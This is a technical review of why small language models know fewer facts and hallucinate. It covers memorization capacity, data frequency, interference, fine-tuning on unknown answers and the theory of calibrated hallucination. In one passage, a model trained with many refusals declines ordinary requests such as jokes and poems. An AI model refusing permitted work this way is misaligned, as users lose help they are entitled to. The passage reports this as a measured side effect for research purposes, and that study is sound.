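In principle, a model with a billion parameters can store tens of millions of facts, yet small models get many fairly ordinary questions wrong, so lack of space is only part of the explanation. The number of facts a small model holds also depends on how often each fact appears in the training text and how much of the model's capacity goes to everything else in that text.

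### How many facts fit

With real text, it is hard to tell which facts a model has stored and which it has guessed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, employer and so on, and trained new models on biographies containing these details. A birth date combined one of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which makes 67,200 possibilities, so storing one takes

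$$\log_2(12\times 28\times 200)\approx 16\text{ bits}$$

All of one person's details, leaving out the name, take 47.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on facts about up to 10 million invented people. Models of every size could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits, a model with a billion parameters could store 125 million birth dates, or the details of about 42 million people, if it stored nothing else. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. This estimate relies on their belief that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is hard to check.

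The models reached 2 bits per parameter only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, counting each appearance of the fact in any wording. With 100 exposures, capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. A single pass through the training text can contain thousands of exposures to a well-known fact and only one to an obscure one.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained very small models, with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, on random strings of tokens and measured how much better the models could predict those strings afterwards. Their figure counts everything a model memorizes, including information it couldn't use to answer a question, so the two figures don't really conflict. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, for which 3.6 bits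 per parameter is about 0.002 bits per token of training text. Much of that text is repetitive or predictable, but the model must still lose most of the details.

Real facts also need a lot of repetition. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models with up to 0.5 billion parameters on a table of facts about real companies, such as founding dates and legal representatives. The number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its size. But the models stored almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes through the data, and the gains only levelled off at about 1,000 passes. Lu and colleagues estimate that storing all 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is about 67 parameters per fact, so a model with a billion parameters would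 have room for 15 million facts. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates to a model more than a thousand times larger than any they trained.

The models also used their capacity inefficiently. Learning who represents each company and which company each person represents took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. Learning to classify product reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another also took up capacity, so models that learned these skills stored fewer facts.

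Compressing small models to run on phones may reduce their capacity somewhat further. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference, but that using 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. They compressed models that were already near their maximum capacity, so a model with unused capacity may lose less.

### Competing with the rest of the text

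The models in these experiments mostly saw nothing but useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" text for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell sharply. The figures with junk text in the table are calculated from their reported losses:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Junk text | Useful bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | About 2 |
| 100 | None | About 1 |
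| 1,000 | 7 tokens per useful token | 0.8 |
| 600 | 7 tokens per useful token | 0.7 |
| 300 | 7 tokens per useful token | 0.3 |
| 100 | 7 tokens per useful token | 0.05 |
| 100, with a marker on useful text | 7 tokens per useful token | 0.5 |

At 0.05 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would store only about 3 million birth dates instead of 125 million. A model trained on data that includes junk still learns common facts fairly well, but misses most of the less common ones. Starting every useful passage with the same special token may be a partial remedy, as the last row shows, because the model learned to give those passages priority. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia.

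Real training text contains an even smaller share of dense factual writing. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that a small model may learn almost none of them, however long it trains. In one experiment, biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the text. A model with 70 million parameters saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

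This model can't have run out of room. If the details were about as varied as those used by Allen-Zhu and Li, all the biographies together would take something like 15 to 20 million bits, and a model of this size can store about 140 million. Gu and colleagues explain the result by what training rewards. A model lowers its prediction error most by using each bit of capacity where it helps most. If a fact appears with frequency $f$, each bit spent on it lowers the error by an amount proportional to $f$. For the rest of the text, suppose the error falls with capacity $M$ as

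$$L(M)=C+A\,M^{-\alpha}$$

The last bit spent on that text then lowers the error by $A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, so a fact is only worth storing if

$$f > A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

This threshold is high for a small model because it can still improve a lot by learning more grammar, common phrases and other widely useful patterns. A large model has already learned most of them, so rarer facts become worth storing. Gu and colleagues measured the threshold as inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, reasonably close to the 1.283 their theory predicted. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

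Another experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this explanation. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they removed nearly half of the biographies and showed the rest more often, the model's score rose to 39.8%. When they removed only 37.5%, the score stayed near zero because each remaining biography still appeared too rarely.

The changes are this abrupt because every invented biography was equally common and equally hard to learn. Real facts vary a lot in both respects, so the number a model knows should grow more gradually with its size. Gu and colleagues found a similar relationship in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 model families. Within each family, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, though the strength of the effect differed between families.

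### Learning a fact and losing it again

The theory assumes that a model ends up using its capacity as well as possible. Actual training adjusts the parameters one batch of text at a time, so a model can learn something from one batch and lose it over the next few hundred.

In an extreme example from Lu and colleagues, a model could say who wrote 76.1% of the books in its training data, but after further training on the longitudes of companies, it could not do so for any of them. Ordinary pretraining mixes different kinds of text throughout, which should make forgetting less severe, but a model might still forget a fact that appears only early in training.

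Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models are especially prone to forgetting what they learn from rare examples. When a small model sees a rare example, it adjusts parameters that it also needs for common text, and later batches of common text push those parameters back before another such example appears. A larger model has learned the common text well enough that those batches change its parameters less, so it keeps some of what it learned from the first example and can build on it when the next one appears.

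Huang and colleagues tested this by training models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with examples of made-up tasks inserted at different rates. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. Models also learned the task less well when the same number of examples came in larger groups, further apart. A model could therefore be more likely to remember one fact than another, even if it saw both equally often.

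In a model with 20 million parameters, the gradients from ordinary text (the adjustments that each batch makes to the parameters) often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task. In a model with a billion parameters, the average overlap was almost zero.

This is good evidence that small models lose rare material during training, but the material was a task with a pattern to learn. A founding date has no such pattern, so it might be easier or harder to retain. The models also trained on at most 210 billion tokens. SmolLM3 trained on more than 50 times as many, which may be enough for a small model to learn some of what it would otherwise miss.

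### How often the training text mentions a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) looked for the effect of rarity in real models by counting the training documents relevant to each TriviaQA question. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

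Questions about common facts may be easier to answer for other reasons, so the researchers also deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a model. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which makes it fairly clear that the documents themselves caused much of the accuracy.

Small models did badly even on common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents in the training data, the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM was less than a quarter as accurate as the largest version. A model of that size has room for these facts, and its training data included plenty of text about them, so competition from other text for its capacity seems a likely reason. The model may also have trouble understanding the questions.

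*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used Wikipedia page views as a simpler measure of popularity. It introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and found that models often failed on questions about the less popular subjects. Giving the models retrieved text helped most with these questions.

Frequency doesn't affect every kind of fact equally. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested whether models rely more on memorized capitals for countries that appear often in the training text, and found a clear effect in only 17 of 31 models. One possible reason is that capitals are common knowledge, so even the less frequently mentioned ones may appear often enough for models to learn.

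Calderon and colleagues also question whether rarity mainly affects storage. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The models had stored the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but had more trouble recalling them. This probably describes large models better than very small ones, since Gemma 3 1B failed to store most of the facts in the study. Anything with a Wikipedia page is also fairly well known compared with most of what exists, so these results may not apply to very obscure facts.

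Newer small models don't seem to be catching up in factual knowledge. Li tested open models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and size explained 91% of the variation across 93 models. Among models of similar size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which could easily be chance. If factual knowledge had become more compact as quickly as reasoning and other skills, the rise should have been about 1.3 points a month. Li argues that better training can teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but can't compress arbitrary facts such as a founding year.

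The strong relationship Li found between model size and factual knowledge is partly a result of how he chose the questions. He removed a question if a more capable reference model got it wrong while a less capable one got it right. This gets rid of ambiguous questions, but it also removes questions about facts that a smaller model holds and a larger one lacks.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted Li's scores better than the number used for each token. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model using 8.8% of its parameters at a time stored only about 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total. A model can therefore run with as little compute as a small one and still store many more facts.

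### Size and topic in one formula

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and topic rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references from memory on each of 24 topics. The broadest topics included health and energy, with more than 8 million works each in OpenAlex, a database of research papers. The narrowest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works.

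A service called SourceVerify searched several databases for each reference and compared details such as the title, authors and year. Each detail scored +1 if it matched, −1 if it was contradicted and 0 if it was unconfirmed. The reference's authenticity score was the weighted average, with negative values set to zero. Smith and colleagues multiplied this by a relevance score from another language model to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

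For the main analysis, they used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use every parameter for every token. The curve that fitted best was

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\big)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. $P$ has to be in billions, because counting single parameters would give every model a nearly perfect score. As before, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula gives these predictions:

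| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The largest model should do better on rural school dropout than the 8-billion-parameter model does on climate change. This doesn't show that size matters much more than frequency, because a model learns a reference from text that mentions that particular paper, and $S$ only counts papers on the topic. Climate change has almost 40,000 times as many papers as rural school dropout, but other texts certainly don't mention each one 40,000 times as often.

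The errors also changed with model size. Of the references from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, 72% passed every check and 13% could not be verified. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 30% and 42%. Most of the rest were only partly verified, often because the model had named a real paper but got the year, journal or a co-author wrong.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of the model's nine political science references were to one book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used just 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. These models had learned the format of a reference, which can be learned from any academic text, but had stored very few actual references.

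Larger models also recalled papers with fewer citations. Among the references that SourceVerify confirmed, the median paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median roughly halved with each tenfold increase in size. Citation counts for individual papers are better evidence for the effect of frequency than the number of papers on a topic.

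### Facts that share the same space

Smith and colleagues attribute their curve to interference between stored facts. A model represents a fact as a direction in the space of its hidden states. A space with $N$ dimensions has only $N$ directions that are exactly at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more facts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but every fact then overlaps slightly with many others.

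When the model looks up a fact, it also picks up a little of the signal from each of the others. If facts are stored in random directions, two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions. This is 0.03 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000, so a larger model has less background noise. Frequent repetition strengthens a fact's own signal, so a small model can recall common facts despite the noise, but not rare ones.

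This could explain why small models often get a fact partly right. If the signal for a paper is only slightly stronger than the noise, the model may recall the title but take the year from a similar paper. It would also fit the results in *Inside-Out*, where probes sometimes found traces of a correct answer that the model never gave.

However, the formula is weak evidence for this explanation. Smith and colleagues had to assume how signal strength depends on frequency and how usable dimensions depend on size, and they couldn't check either assumption separately. They say the theory motivates the formula but doesn't derive it. The overwriting that Huang and colleagues observed could produce a similar curve, and both kinds of interference may well happen in the same model.

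### What the formula leaves out

Model size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explains 42%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, so no formula based only on size and topic could predict both. Gemma 3 12B, which has 50% more parameters than the Llama model, scored only 0.11. Later training can also affect the score. Hermes, a further fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the base model.

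The study is observational, and larger models may also have had better training data. The controlled experiments with invented biographies avoid this problem but used much smaller models. The two kinds of evidence support each other fairly well, at least on the general point that small models need more repetition to learn a fact.

The test covered only one kind of fact, scholarly references, and all of them were in English. The models could list any papers on the topic, so the test favours famous ones. A random sample of papers on the same topic would probably be much harder. The prompt required exactly ten references and no commentary, which left little room for an answer such as "I don't know".

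The lead author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked the service without him and found that its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time. All 17 disagreements were about real papers that SourceVerify had failed to confirm, so it probably didn't inflate the scores. If it fails more often on obscure papers, it could make rare topics look somewhat harder than they are.

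The formula is least reliable far outside the range of models used to fit it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, a difference too large to come from rounding. Both numbers are at least 80 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula, so neither is much use as a forecast. They are large enough, though, that for a topic this obscure, giving a model access to a library catalogue would probably be far cheaper than making it larger.

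## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

Small models store fewer facts than large ones, but in SFT they often train on the same example answers. Suppose one of these answers gives 1923 as the year a small university opened, and the base model has not stored that date. Fine-tuning makes "1923" more probable after this question. Learning the date would probably take many repetitions, but the model can also lower its error by learning the simpler pattern of answering such questions confidently with a specific year. It will then tend to give a year for other universities too, even when it hasn't stored one.

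Small models should run into this problem more often, because answers written by people or larger models contain many facts that a small model lacks. This is inferred from small models' lower recall, not measured directly. The closest figures come from Becker and colleagues, who tested whether two base models could recall the claims in one set of example answers. Of the claims that required knowledge, Qwen3 4B failed to recall 20.6% and OLMo 3 7B 19.3%. The two models come from different families, so this small gap is very weak evidence about the effect of size.

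### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a precise version of this mechanism. Let $D_{\text{unf}}$ be the training examples whose answers the base model doesn't know. The model can't link these questions to their answers, but it can still learn the best guess that ignores the question:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}L(P,s_i)$$

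Here $s_i$ is the example answer to question $x_i$, and $L$ is the training loss. In SFT, the best such guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix for any unfamiliar question.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C.

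One experiment with trivia questions varied which training examples had "I don't know" as the answer. A model trained only on true answers gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" as the answer instead, the model increasingly abstained. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The "I don't know" examples therefore have to match what a particular model doesn't know in order to teach it when to abstain.

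Reward models can also guess when they score unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained one on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, which included true facts the reward model couldn't recognize, so it learned to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. They trained another on answers from Llama 2 7B, its own base model, so the unfamiliar claims in its training data were mostly false. Reinforcement learning with the first reward model raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53%, and with the second to 64%. A reward model trained on preferences could therefore favour false details even if every training answer was labelled correctly.

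### Learning unknown facts slowly

The harm also depends on how long training lasts, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They put each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, then sorted the questions into four groups:

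| Group | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is right, but some samples are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

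They then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a closed Google model, on training sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. When half the training set was unknown, continuing to 50 passes lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. Because the model always gave an answer, false answers increased by the same amount.

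A simple formula describes the pattern fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning unknown examples that make up a tenth of the set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell on facts the model had known well. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

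Training only on the facts the model knew best wasn't ideal either. At the best stopping point, accuracy was 40.5% after training on highly known examples and 43.6% after training on maybe-known ones. The format was the same in both cases, so the difference is evidence against the strong claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining but learns more than style from fine-tuning.

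In the same study, a model fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the answer to the unknown examples answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all questions, that is about 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong when the original answers were used. The model gave far fewer false answers, but it also withheld some right ones.

### Forgetting through similar names

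The same loss occurs in small models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

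But Kaplan and colleagues doubt that imitation explains this loss. They invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should lower accuracy equally. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4.

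Their explanation is interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" more likely as the answer for Milan. The results for partly scrambled names fit this well. With 10,000 invented places of each kind, the closer the names were to real cities in the base model's hidden states, the more the model forgot:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
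|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts scrambled | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part scrambled | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

I don't think this refutes the blind-guess account. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the model used to get right, whereas the experiments with "I don't know" showed how a model handles questions it could never answer. Fine-tuning on unknown facts may well cause both forgetting and guessing.

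Accuracy fell less with ordinary instruction data. Training the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered its accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. A penalty for drifting from an earlier snapshot's output probabilities raised the final accuracy to 85.2%, and a judge model rated the answers about as highly as before. Much of the forgetting therefore seems avoidable.

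### Removing claims the model can't recall

Becker and colleagues took the idea to real chat data, using the base version of Qwen3 4B and the same crowd-written conversations as in their OLMo 3 runs. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has five steps:

1. GPT-5 mini splits each example answer into single claims, about 18 on average, and marks those that require knowledge.
2. For each of those claims, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
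3. The base model answers every question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini checks whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.
5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the example without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

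One example answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27%, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, all ten times, so the method removed the sentence even though it was true. The method also makes mistakes. It removed a claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 because three of the ten answers named the wrong city, although nine had the right year.

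The table shows how Qwen3 4B described 500 people after training on different versions of the data. The middle row shows results for an older method that removes claims that the base model gives a low probability. The counts of unsupported claims are again estimates.

| Example answers | Declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
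| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite made the model more cautious but not more knowledgeable. The number of supported claims fell by half, mainly because the model declined to describe 252 people, half of the total. It was mostly right to leave them out, since for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, the ordinary model had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who won a television talent show.

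A fairer comparison covers only the 248 people whom both models described. For them, the ordinary model made 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and the cautious one made 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%, so most of the 20-point gain in the table came from declining the harder cases. The older method preserved true claims better on this test, removing about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. Training on the base model's own answers, as FLAME does, didn't help here.

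Recall Rewrite changes two things at once, because it removes unknown claims and adds 302 refusals to the training data. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test in which every version had the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same 1,777 other examples. Only the mix of known and unknown claims in those examples was meant to differ:

| Known share of claims that require knowledge | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share supported |
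|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The refusals evidently had little effect when the other examples still contained facts the model didn't know. This fits the blind-guess account, since those examples train the model to answer anyway. The harm doesn't seem proportional to the share of unknown facts, though, because half unknown was about as bad as all unknown. The test used one base model, and the examples with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

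The number of refusals also matters. In a separate run with 100 refusals instead of 302, the model declined only 66 biographies. But more refusals had side effects. The main Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems, which hardly depend on recalling facts.

### Learning from its own false statements

Example answers can contain claims that are false or unknown to the model, and models that reason in writing also produce such claims themselves during reinforcement learning. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers the question correctly, rewarding the final answer makes the whole text more likely, including the false claim about Arizona.

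Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain false statements from reasoning that led to a right answer. They trained four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and two Olmo models with 7 billion, using 3,609 questions from TriviaQA or from a set of stories. For the story questions, they first trained the models on the stories themselves. They made each false statement an option in a multiple-choice question and compared how often a model picked it before and after the training step that rewarded the reasoning containing it.

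After training, the models picked the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.17 points. Retracting a statement made almost no difference, an average of 0.08 points. The models also became 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was the correct option. The effect was strongest for hard questions, possibly because GRPO gives rare successes more weight. A single right answer among five gets an advantage of +2, compared with +0.5 for each right answer when four are right.

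Smaller models may have more falsehoods to memorize, although they didn't consistently memorize each one more strongly. On TriviaQA, 41.9% of the reasoning sentences from Qwen3 4B contained a false statement, compared with 26.9% for the 14B model. These rates are more direct evidence about size than the counts of unknown claims, although they describe text the models wrote themselves.

Picking an option is easier than writing a falsehood unprompted, so the results don't show how many more errors users would see. But the probability of writing the false statements after the original question did rise sharply. Accuracy on TriviaQA still improved slightly overall, so a correctness reward can make a model more accurate while making some of its errors harder to remove. Yang and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because their models answered without written reasoning.

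### Can later training repair the damage?

More SFT data doesn't seem to be enough to fix these errors. When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on Tülu 3, a much larger dataset, the model declined to write one biography, and 34.4% of its claims were supported, a slightly smaller share than with the small dataset.

Later training stages look more promising. The OLMo 3 checkpoints declined much more often after DPO and reinforcement learning, and the official Qwen3 4B Instruct does better still. It declined 243 biographies, nearly as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as that model. Full chat training can evidently produce a model that is both cautious and detailed. But Qwen3's developer, Alibaba, hasn't released the version from before the later stages, so it's unclear whether they repaired the damage or there was little to repair.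 The test material may also have been in the official model's training data.

Training a model to decline can stop it from inventing a biography, but can't restore a fact it has forgotten. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some of these facts may still be in the weights but harder to recall. Rewarding correct answers might recover them, since it mostly helps with answers a model can already produce occasionally, but none of these experiments tested that. Such training may also add new errors if it includes written reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal found that falsehoods from early in training generally persisted through a second pass over the data, and that a small penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the effect by only 0.52 points.

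Prevention may be easier than correction. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 matched their instruction examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Recall Rewrite cost about \$44 for 3,468 examples. At that price per example, checking the 2.15 million SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct would cost about \$27,000, or more if the answers were longer.

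## Why models guess when they do not know

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers can teach a small model to guess, but models also make things up before any fine-tuning. A model that lacks a fact could write "I don't know", yet it often writes a false answer. OpenAI's explanation is that pretraining pushes a model towards some errors even if all its training text is true, and that most of the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

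### Writing true statements and recognizing them

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that base models meeting a calibration condition must state falsehoods at a certain rate about "arbitrary" facts. These are facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from the rest of the training text. The proof doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on mistakes in its data.

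OpenAI generalized the result by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. Let $V$ be the set of true statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The training text is a sample from a distribution $p$ that contains only true statements, and $\hat p$ gives the model's own probabilities. In the judging task, half of the statements come from $p$ and half are random picks from $E$. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If it misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ of them, the share of falsehoods in its own writing is at least

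$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The reasoning is fairly short. The model can misjudge a statement in two ways:

- It may accept a false one. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of $E$ that the model accepts can't exceed the probability that it writes one of those falsehoods.
- It may reject a true one. The share of $p$ that the model rejects is within $\delta$ of the share of its own writing that it rejects. That writing consists of the remaining falsehoods and some true statements, which together have a probability of at most $|V|/|E|$.

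Adding the two shares gives twice the judging error on one side, and at most $\text{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$ on the other.

The calibration term $\delta$ is the gap between the share of $p$ that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. If the gap were large, training would not yet have finished, because just scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions of its training text.

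If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from a wrong one better than chance, so it misjudges about 50% of the time. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, a calibrated model's error rate when writing a birthday is at least roughly twice that. Nearly every birthday it writes for these people will therefore be false.

### Facts seen once

Alan Turing's method can estimate how often such people come up by counting the items that have appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays don't appear in the text at all.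 A calibrated base model should therefore get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

The full bound includes some corrections. With $N$ training statements, of which a share $s$ are the only one about their subject, OpenAI proves that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

If $s$ is 20%, the error rate must be at least 18.9% minus $\delta$ with a billion birthday statements, and at least 15.3% minus $\delta$ with 10 million. With only 10,000 statements, the corrections are larger than $s$, so the bound sets no meaningful minimum. OpenAI also describes a calibrated method whose error rate would be barely above $s$, so for large amounts of text, a calibrated model could not do much better than 20%.

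Patterns that recur throughout the text, such as grammar, don't cause this problem (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). This helps explain why a model can write a grammatically correct sentence with a wrong date in it.

The theory treats each answer as random and independent of all others, but a person's name often hints at their native language. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors, so the real rate could be higher. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's original framework has no separate notion of truth. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

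The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound either. The bound applies to any learner, including one with unlimited memory, so it can't explain why small models do worse than large ones. OpenAI deals with limited models separately, by putting into the first formula the lowest judging error that any model of a given kind could achieve. For example, a model that sees only the previous two words can't know whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong half the time. A small model that needs hundreds of repetitions to store a fact is limited in a similar way. It may fail to learn facts that appear ten times in its training text, so the share of facts it can't judge may be far above $s$.

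Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished chat model. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would fail the calibration condition because it wouldn't produce dates as often as ordinary text does. Later training can break that condition, but it has to include an incentive to abstain.

### What a wrong answer costs

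If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a model with a chance $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing never lowers its score. OpenAI examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a decent answer containing a hallucination.

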